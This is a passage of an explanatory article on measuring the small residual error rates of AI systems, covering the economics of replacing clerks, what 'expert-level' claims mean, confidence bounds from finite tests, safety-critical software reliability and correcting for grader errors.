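# Measuring the last few percent: expert-level claims and the residual error rates of AI systems

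## What a residual error rate is and when it matters

The residual error rate of an AI system is the share of tasks arising in real use that the system still gets wrong. It is 100% minus the success rate, which most people call accuracy, so a system that succeeds on 97% of its tasks has a residual error rate of 3%. It matters most for systems that are already good. People know to supervise software that fails on half its tasks, but if it fails on only 3%, someone will probably call it expert-level. Whether anyone can rely on it then depends on how many failures the job can tolerate and how serious each one is.

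A company whose software processes a million supplier invoices a year at 97% accuracy would get 30,000 of them wrong, or about 120 every working day. The errors could range from a misspelt street name to paying a supplier ten times what the company owed. An accuracy of 97% is realistic. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate other software, reports 96.6% accuracy at reconciling invoices for a small model that anyone can download and run on a single graphics card.

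Accuracy is a poor scale for judging improvement here. Going from 95% to 99% adds four points and cuts the number of wrong invoices in a million from 50,000 to 10,000, a fivefold drop. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but cuts the errors tenfold, to 1,000. Engineers call each tenfold cut another "nine". VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work." This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, then with steady work a chart of accuracy will seem to flatten out near 100% while the errors keep falling by the same factor.

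### What the rate depends on

A residual error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one task. Suppose an invoice has ten fields that matter, such as the amount, currency and bank account, and the software reads each correctly 99.7% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten fields are correct on about 97% of invoices. A vendor could honestly quote either number. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical framework with no test data of its own, treats the choice of unit as part of the definition of the error rate, because per-field and per-document rates measure different things.

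The rate also depends on the distribution of use, which is the mix of tasks the system handles in practice. Suppose 95% of the invoices are clean digital files, on which the software errs 1% of the time, and 5% are crumpled scans, on which it errs 41% of the time. The overall error rate is 3%. On a test set in which only 1% of the invoices are scans, the same software would have an error rate of 1.4%. The scans are a tail case, a rare kind of task or input on which failure is much more likely, or much more harmful, than average. In this example, they account for about two thirds of the errors in actual use.

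Severity is how much harm one error does. In Lonkar's example, the software reads an amount of 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. A metric that counts wrong characters will rate this only about as badly as a typo or two in the small print. Severity also depends as much on the job as on the mistake. Lonkar puts a date in a middle class of importance when it feeds a search index, and in the most serious class when it sets a legal filing deadline.

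Lonkar proves that a weighted average alone cannot handle this. Suppose two bill-paying programs are scored on ten equally weighted abilities, one of which is reading the amount. A program that is perfect on the other nine but never gets an amount right scores 90%, while one that manages 85% on every ability scores 85%. The first program scores higher even though it is useless for paying bills.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences, and that a part that rarely fails but fails catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly. The US aviation regulator's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours, and no comparable target applies to minor errors such as a misspelt street name.

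When a person or a program checks the output, the final error rate, which is the share of tasks still wrong after the check, also matters. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a worked example with assumed inputs, in which a system for approving applications fails on 3% of decisions and each resulting harm costs $50,000. The expected loss is $1,275 per decision if 85% of the failures go through, and $225 if human reviewers catch 85% of them. The residual error rate is 3% in both cases. The reviewers' catch rate is also assumed, and would have to be measured in practice.

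### Errors that recur and errors that strike at random

Two systems with the same 3% error rate can fail in different ways. One might get the same 3% of invoices wrong on every run, while the other has a 3% chance of getting any given invoice wrong each time it runs. If the errors recur on a kind of invoice that the user can recognise, the user can give that kind to a person and leave the rest to the system. If the errors are random, every output is equally likely to be wrong, and the user must either check them all or accept the losses.

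Rabanser and colleagues make this argument about AI agents in general, and note that one cannot distinguish the two systems from an accuracy figure. Their example of random error is an AI agent that approves an insurance claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next, which creates a legal problem in addition to the error.

Recurring errors are no less serious, though. Software that always misreads one supplier's template will overpay that supplier every month until somebody notices. The user can divide up the work only after finding out what the misread invoices have in common, which may take many errors.

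Something like both patterns appears in practice. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of how well models read financial documents, found that specialised document-reading systems tended to make fixed, repetitive mistakes, for instance around dashes and spacing, which a company could more easily write a rule for. General-purpose models made errors that varied from sample to sample, even when the layouts were similar. In one case, GPT-5 dropped an entire paragraph containing financial facts. This finding is only suggestive, because it concerns variation between documents, while the distinction above concerns repeated runs on the same document.

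### When replacing a person pays

Suppose the company wants to replace its clerks with the software and have nobody check the results. Handling an invoice costs the labour or the computing, plus the error rate times the loss from an error. The replacement pays if that total is lower for the AI, which rearranges to:

> (AI error rate − human error rate) × loss per error < saving per case

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use a more general scheme. They set a dollar price on each wrong answer, equal to what the user would pay to avoid it, and also price delay and declining to answer. The rule above includes only the price of a wrong answer and the running cost.

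Suppose a clerk costs $5 per invoice and gets 0.5% of them wrong, an AI costs $0.10 per invoice, and an error costs $500 on average, whoever makes it. The AI saves $4.90 per invoice, which is 0.98% of the cost of an error. It therefore breaks even when its error rate is 0.98 percentage points higher than the clerk's, or 1.48%.

At 97% accuracy, each invoice costs $0.10 to process with the AI system plus $15 in expected losses, compared with a total of $7.50 for the clerk. Over a million invoices, using the system leaves the company $7.6 million worse off. At 99% accuracy, the AI's total cost is $5.10 per invoice, and the company saves $2.4 million. This two-point difference determines whether using the system is a good decision, but it would look like noise on most benchmark charts.

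The threshold moves a great deal with the loss per error:

| Loss per error | AI breaks even at an error rate of | Result per case at 97% accuracy | Result per case at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10.3% | saves $3.65 | saves $4.65 |
| $500 | 1.48% | loses $7.60 | saves $2.40 |
| $50,000 | 0.51% | loses $1,245.10 | loses $245.10 |

A system that is right nine times in ten is good enough when each error costs $50. When each error costs $50,000, the labour saving is worth very little by comparison, and the AI loses money if it makes more than about one more error than the clerk in every 10,000 cases, however cheap it is to run. A difference that small is also the hardest to detect, because it takes a very large test sample.

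Thresholds in the high nineties apply beyond the invoice example. A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in January 2026 that tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating when reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify.

Some economic measures of AI leave this effect out by design. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, 2025) defines the expected cost of obtaining one correct solution and compares it with the price of hiring an expert. If attempts are independent, that cost is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. The invoice software would cost 10.3 cents per correct solution at 97% accuracy and 10.1 cents at 99%, against roughly $5 for the clerk, so it is nearly fifty times cheaper at either accuracy. This measure is sensible when the user can recognise and discard wrong answers, but it leaves out nearly all of the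 cost for a company that pays whatever amount the software produces.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that running costs are probably tiny compared with the cost of mistakes, and the invoice figures, ten cents against $15, support this. The weak point is the cost of a mistake, which has to be estimated. For medical diagnosis, they give a figure of about $1,000 based on malpractice data, but their formula gives $333. A threefold difference in the loss changes the break-even point substantially. Malpractice payouts also leave out most of what a patient loses from a wrong diagnosis, so even the higher figure looks low as a measure of harm.

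An average loss can mislead in two further ways. First, an average of $500 might mean 99 errors at $50 and one at about $45,000. Of the 30,000 errors a year at 97% accuracy, some 300 would then account for nine tenths of the damage, and fixing the other 29,700 would reduce the company's losses by only about a tenth. Second, people and machines may make different mistakes. Suppose the clerk's errors still cost $500 each but the AI's cost $2,000, because the AI drops minus signs while the clerk mostly picks the wrong expense code. The AI would then save money only if it erred on fewer than 0.37% of invoices, so it would have to be more accurate than the clerk even though it is fifty times cheaper.

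### Four things "expert-level" can mean

When a developer or a newspaper calls a system expert-level, the claim could be any of these:

1. It beats experts on an exam.
2. Judges who do not know which is which like its work at least as much as an expert's.
3. Its average error rate is no higher than an expert's.
4. Its rate of *severe* errors is no higher than an expert's.

None of them guarantees the next. Only the last two are about error rates at all, and the break-even rule needs an error rate.

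In medicine, a high exam score can fall far short of establishing the fourth claim. Language models score near the maximum on the standard tests of medical knowledge. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested them on cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with panels of physicians rating the possible actions by how much harm they could do. Depending on the model, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. These are not residual error rates for everyday practice, because the cases had already puzzled a generalist and the automatic grader was strict, often marking an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases. Even so, a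 hospital could not have told from exam scores whether its model's rate was closer to 3% or 25%.

Many recent headlines are based on blind preference. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by experienced people in the same trade. The best model they tested won or tied 47.6% of the time, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reported as getting close to expert level. Newer models have since passed 50%. But a preference shows only which of two documents is better, and the losing one may be anything from usable to disastrous. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of it "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ratings, about 3% of all ratings, covered things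 like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate that GPT-5, used unchecked, was 474 times cheaper than the experts, who cost $361 a task on average. It was only 1.18 times cheaper when an expert reviewed each piece and redid the ones that fell short. They acknowledge that neither figure includes the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how much this omission matters. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, that is at most a little under 2% of everything it produced. Assuming that the experts never made such mistakes and that the merely bad work cost nothing, the saving from using GPT-5 unchecked would disappear once the average catastrophe cost about $20,000, and a wrong diagnosis or a fraud could easily cost that much.

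Matching experts on average error rate comes closer to what a buyer needs, and it is enough if the machine's errors do about as much harm as a person's, which they did not in the example of the clerk and the minus signs. Wu and colleagues partly address the fourth claim by scoring physicians and models on a measure that weights errors by severity. Many of the models scored better than generalist physicians, including physicians who had AI help. But in a composite score, many small successes can still offset a grave failure. Finding out whether a system makes severe errors as rarely as an expert does requires counting the severe errors separately for both, and there may be only one or two in a thousand cases.

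## What a finite test can show about a small error rate

Suppose the company in the invoice example tests its software on 300 invoices and finds no errors. The residual error rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.2%, because software that gets one invoice in 500 wrong has a better than even chance of processing 300 without a mistake. The rate is very unlikely to be 3%, because software with that rate would process all 300 correctly in only about one test in 9,000.

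To turn this into a formula, assume that every task has the same probability *p* of failure and that failures are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* tasks is then (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate that survives is the solution of:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

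If a system completes n tasks without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate, the highest rate still compatible with the result, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 tasks without an error and about 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

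Even good software often fails such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the 1% rate the company wants to demonstrate, the software processes all 300 invoices without an error only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it needs a true error rate of about 0.07%, roughly one-thirteenth of the 1% rate.

### When a few failures occur

If the software makes *k* errors in *n* tasks, the same reasoning gives a range. The upper limit is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Both come from the binomial formula for the chance of exactly *i* errors:

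> P(i errors) = [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Statisticians call the result an exact 95% interval because it uses the binomial formula rather than the bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when errors are few.

Three errors in 100 invoices give an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. That range includes the 1.48% at which the software broke even in the earlier example, so the company still could not tell whether it would save or lose money. Thirty errors in 1,000 give the same observed accuracy, 97%, but a narrower interval, from 2.0% to 4.3%. That range is entirely above the break-even rate, so the company could conclude that the software would lose money.

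A company that expects a few errors can plan for them by running a longer test and allowing some failures. For a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, the binomial formula gives:

| Errors allowed | Tasks needed | True error rate at which a system passes four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.17% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.48% |

The longer tests are fairer to a good system, but the company has to pick a row before it starts. If it plans for 299 tasks but extends the test to 473 after finding one error, it gets two chances to pass, and a system with a true error rate of 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

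### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two systems takes many more tasks than putting a bound on one, because both error rates are uncertain. The standard sample size for each system is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring a difference where there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For accuracies of 99% and 99.5%, the error rates are 0.01 and 0.005, and the formula gives about 4,700 tasks per system. The testers should then expect about 47 errors from the first system and 23 from the second.

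Telling 97% accuracy from 99% takes about 770 tasks per system, while telling 99.9% from 99.95% takes 47,000. When one error rate is half the other, the required sample grows tenfold each time both rates fall tenfold. In the earlier example, where each error cost $50,000, a gap of about one extra error in 10,000 cases mattered. Detecting that gap would take roughly 8 million invoices each for the AI and the clerk.

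Giving both systems the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to tell which is better, since only tasks where one succeeds and the other fails help distinguish them. If the 99.5% system fails only on tasks that the 99% system also gets wrong, about 1,600 shared tasks are enough. If their errors are unrelated, using the same tasks doesn't reduce the number needed.

### What the formulas assume

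All of this assumes that the test items are drawn independently from the distribution of use, that the system stays the same, and that the grader notices every failure. Real tests often break at least one of these assumptions. For example, errors in the answer key can cause the grader to miss failures.

The bound assumes that errors are independent. If 3,000 test invoices come from 100 suppliers, thirty from each, and the software either reads a supplier's template correctly every time or never, the company has effectively run only 100 tests. If it finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, not 0.1%. When the correlation is weaker, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size from 3,000 invoices to about 770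 and raises the bound to roughly 0.4%.

A larger sample does not make up for a test that leaves out part of the distribution of use. If 5% of real invoices are crumpled scans and the test contains none, a million error-free results cannot bring the upper bound on the error rate below 5%, because the software might fail on every crumpled scan. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that nobody could yet test a program on one selection of inputs and use the result to predict its reliability under another.

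The bound also applies only to the version that the company tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used past improvement to forecast the reliability of Waymo's self-driving cars. They fitted several statistical models of improving reliability to data on 528 occasions when a human took over from a car, and corrected the models for past bias. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests but not for safety claims, because the latest update might have made the car much worse and the trend line would not change until the next failure.

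Repeated attempts are a related problem. A system with a 1% error rate completes 300 tasks without an error about 5% of the time. A developer who tests 14 versions with this error rate has about an even chance of seeing at least one error-free run. If the developer publishes only that run, the stated bound on the error rate is invalid.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced these limits long before anyone needed to test a language model. Butler and Finelli (1991) worked out the consequences for flight control in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They treat a running program as a series of inputs, each with the same small probability *p* of causing a failure. With *K* inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or approximately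 1 − e^(−Kpt). Hours of operation therefore take the place of the number of tasks in the rule of three.

Butler and Finelli's target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, or one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. The expected wait for one failure is about 1.1 million years with a single unit, 11,415 years with 100 units running in parallel, and 114 years with 10,000. One failure is too little evidence to tell such a system from one that is ten times worse. To do that with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, they need three failures, which takes 10,000 units about 342 years.

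They also reject two apparent shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They did this for a small program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. At that pace, the program would reach the target after testers had removed about 17 bugs. But finding the last of these would take some 22 billion test cases on average. Running them would take 42 years if the program handled one input a minute in service and the tests ran a thousand times faster.

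The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Having three AI models vote on an answer also assumes independent failures, and models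 trained on similar data may well share mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging slows down. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so testers remove them first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In one study of large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

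Their best-known result concerns a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing. They assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate λ, so that the chance of a clean run of *t₀* hours is e^(−λt₀). To represent an observer with no prior opinion, they give every value of λ equal weight. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all values of λ gives:

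> P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires first observing a billion.

If every error rate between 0 and 100% is considered equally likely before testing, then after 300 invoices without an error, the chance that the next 300 are also error-free is about one half. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1%, which agrees with the rule of three. These results are compatible because a rate of 0.3%, for example, is below 1% but still leaves a substantial chance of an error in the next 300 invoices.

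Littlewood and Strigini admit that the equal weighting is the weak point, because it treats an absurdly unreliable program as no less plausible than a decent one. They therefore repeat the exercise for an observer with real prior beliefs, who wants to be 50% confident that the program will run for a million hours without failure after only 1,000 failure-free hours of testing. In one example that meets this requirement, the observer gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting that long before the test begins. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from the prior beliefs.

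Regulators have responded in two ways. British nuclear guidelines did not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so plants had to have other protection. Civil aviation guidance set no numerical error rate for software and called for good development practice instead. The first approach seems better for AI, because it limits claims to what can be tested and requires the rest of the system to protect against the remaining risk.

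### How many miles a self-driving car would need

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula for a test with no failures to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

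That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% of its value requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A test with 80% power to show that the cars are safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles if they are 20% safer, and 215 billion if they are only 5% safer.

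The figure of 96 errors depends only on the precision wanted, so it applies to other systems too. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within a fifth of its value, a company needs about 9,600 invoices.

The estimate that testing would take centuries depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is fair, and actual driving records have since become a source of evidence. But a fleet of 100,000 cars would already be in public use. Kalra and Paddock's calculation concerns what a developer can show before release, and they conclude that test-driving alone cannot show enough about deaths.

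More frequent events are much easier to measure. Reported crashes happened 190 times per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet crashes no more often than people do. Similarly, the company can measure the rate of all errors in the invoices fairly easily, but measuring the rate of ruinous ones takes great effort.

### Using what is known before the test

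The mileage calculation takes into account only how far a car has driven. A researcher who worked on the main alternative writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that it is still a useful check, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is too optimistic. But developers take many precautions, which justify some confidence in a car before it has driven its first mile.

Bayesian inference can include that confidence, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details. Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that the error rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief.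 The assessor uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test, so any other prior that fits the belief would give at least as much confidence.

For a clean test, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts the assessor's confidence θ exactly on the engineering goal ε, and all the remaining probability just above the bound *p* that the assessor wants to claim. The confidence in the claim after *n* clean tasks is then:

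> θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a car is as safe as a human driver, where the goal is to make it a hundred times safer. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. In this example, the method reduces the testing needed only for an assessor who starts with roughly even odds or better that the car meets the goal.

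The saving is similar at the error rates that matter for office work. To show that an invoice error rate is below 0.1%, with a goal of 0.01%, the formula requires about 830 error-free invoices at 90% prior confidence and 5,700 at 10%, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

The method also has drawbacks. The assessor can never claim a rate better than the engineering goal, however long the system runs without a failure, because the stated belief gives no reason to think the system exceeds that goal. The method can also require much more testing after a single failure. To claim about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while Bayesian inference with equal weight on all rates needs only 1.15 billion.

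Justifying 90% confidence in the first place is harder. Zhao and colleagues look to simple safety systems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. An invoice company could similarly use a fixed rule to block any payment that does not match the purchase order, which would justify confidence about overpayments but not about every other error. There is no accepted equivalent for the machine-learning part itself. A developer's record is weak support. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give, five successes in five earlier projects justify only a 6 in 7 expectation that the next will succeed, and only if the projects are alike. Zhao and colleagues agree that nobody has worked out how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

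#### When the tests may be correlated

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to an assessor who is not certain that the tests are independent. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without failure, and the engineering goal is a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. An assessor who is sure of independence can claim, at 99% confidence, a failure probability below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence and suspects that the outcomes may be positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, more than two thousand times higher.

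Under the worst prior, an assessor's confidence in a system eventually starts to fall as the run of tests without a failure grows longer. Even a system that exactly meets a goal of one failure in 100,000 tests has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. But if the tests either all pass or all fail, a bad system can be almost as likely to pass all of them as to pass one. This could happen because every test case was easy or because the program that checks the answers was broken. Such explanations become relatively more likely as the run grows longer. A few failures can raise the assessor's confidence, because they show that the tests can detect errors.

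This is a worst case by design, and most assessors would not hold the beliefs that produce it. Still, an assessor who sees an implausibly long run without errors should check the test before trusting the result. Planting some known errors to see whether the grader catches them would remove much of the doubt for very little money.

#### When the system changes

Some evidence from before an update can still be used after it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a joint prior over the failure rates before and after a change, which lets an assessor state a partial belief about how the two rates are related. An assessor with good reason to think that the new version is no worse than the old one can use some of the old version's record as evidence about the new one. The same approach applies when a system moves to a new environment.

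How much test evidence carries over from one version of a system to the next depends on how well the assessor can justify treating them as similar. An engineer who replaces one module of a conventional program can often argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on any input, so that argument is much harder to make, and without it the assessor has to start counting error-free tasks from zero again.

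#### When the log leaves out the kind of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when operating records lack detail. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's planned move. The monitor can fail by interrupting needlessly or by missing a real danger, and a log may record only that it failed.

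Distinguishing between the two kinds of mistake makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can matter a great deal after a single failure. In the main example, the monitor makes its first mistake after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the assessor takes the kind of mistake into account, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10¹³ further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that combines the two kinds would require. Under a weaker prior, no number of further correct decisions is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor almost never makes one of the two kinds of mistake. A single mistake of that kind is therefore strong evidence that the monitor is bad.

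The "conservative" calculation on the coarse log is therefore not conservative. To fix this, Salako and Muhammad work through every possible split of the failures between the two kinds and keep the lowest resulting confidence. Their numbers come from illustrative priors with extremely small error rates, so the factor of a thousand will not apply to ordinary software. They also stress that the results hold only between significant updates. Even so, recording whether an error was an overpayment or a misspelt street name takes almost no effort.

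### Which rates a company can test

The rule of three makes it easy to estimate what direct testing costs. The table assumes a clean test at 95% confidence. One column uses $5 per answer, the cost of the clerk in the invoice example. The other uses $361, the average cost of an expert's work in GDPval, the comparison of models with professionals described earlier.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Cost at $5 a task | Cost at $361 a task |
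|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $1,500 | $108,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $15,000 | $1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $150,000 | $10.8 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $15 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | $15 billion | $1.1 trillion |

These cost estimates are somewhat too low, because a clerk who gets 0.5% of invoices wrong cannot alone certify that software has an error rate of 0.1%. Even so, a company can often test directly for rates between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ if the tasks are cheap to check or the stakes justify the expense. Where a program can check the answers, the company may be able to test for rates as low as 10⁻⁶. Searching for failures instead of waiting for them can also get more out of the same budget.

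Direct testing before release cannot establish an error rate near 10⁻⁹, even if grading becomes cheaper. If even one real task in a million is of a kind that the test leaves out, the system could fail every task of that kind, so no number of error-free results can bring the upper bound on its error rate below 10⁻⁶.

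## Errors in answer keys and graders

The calculations so far assume that the grader, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as correct, is always right. Real graders miss some errors, and they also raise false alarms by marking correct work as wrong. An answer-key error, which is a test item whose official answer, specification or scoring rule is wrong, can cause either mistake. The error rate that a test reports is therefore:

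> observed error rate = true error rate × detection rate + (1 − true error rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the invoice software has a true error rate of 1%, and the grader detects 90% of the errors but marks 2% of the correct invoices as wrong. In a test of 10,000 invoices, 100 are wrong and the grader detects 90 of them. It also marks 198 of the 9,900 correct ones as wrong. The observed error rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the reported errors are false.

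In practice, a test cannot measure an error rate much smaller than its own. This grader would report an error rate of 2% even for perfect software. If the developers cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the observed rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%. Telling the two versions apart would take about 6,000 invoices per version, compared with about 1,050 with a perfect grader.

The same grader makes bad software look better than it is, because it misses more errors than it falsely reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of mistake cancel out at one particular error rate, which is 16.7% for this grader. Below that rate, false alarms outnumber missed errors, so they are the main problem for anyone measuring a small residual error rate.

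A bad answer key marks the same correct answers wrong on every run, so repeating the test does not average out these errors, and they limit the score a model can reach. According to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, contain errors. No model can score much above 93% without cheating, and the leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Similar flaws are one reason nobody can fit a 99% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 99% of the time.

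### Correcting the observed rate

If the grader's own error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

> true error rate = (observed error rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

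The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports J for language models grading other models' answers to biology questions. The lowest value was 0.09, which turns an error of one percentage point in the observed rate into an error of about eleven points in the corrected rate.

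The invoice grader has an excellent J of 0.88, but the correction is still unstable because the false-alarm rate is twice the error rate. Suppose the company estimates the false-alarm rate from 500 invoices that people have confirmed are correct, and the grader failed 10 of them. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%. The corrected error rate is about 2.2% at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end.

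To estimate the 1% error rate to within a fifth of its value this way, people would have to check about 24,000 correct invoices, even if the machine graded an unlimited number. Without the machine grader, they would need to check only about 9,600. As a rough rule, this correction saves human work only when the grader's false-alarm rate is lower than the error rate being measured.

When two models are compared, a grader may find one model's errors easier to spot, so a correction for the grader's mistakes should be measured separately for each model. In Fiedler's biology test, one grader had a J of 0.18 on answers from one model and 0.53 on answers from the other. In one case, using the same correction for both models gave an estimate that favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

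### Adding a small human-checked sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), makes better use of the human checks. A machine grades a large sample, a person checks a random part of it, and the estimate is:

> human error rate in the checked part + λ × (machine's error rate in the large sample − machine's error rate in the checked part)

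Suppose the automated grader marks 2.9% of 100,000 invoices as wrong. A person checks 2,000 of them and finds errors in 1.1%. The grader marked 3.2% of the same 2,000 as wrong, so they were probably a little worse than average. With λ set to 0.3, the estimated error rate is 1.1% + 0.3 × (2.9% − 3.2%), or about 1.0%.

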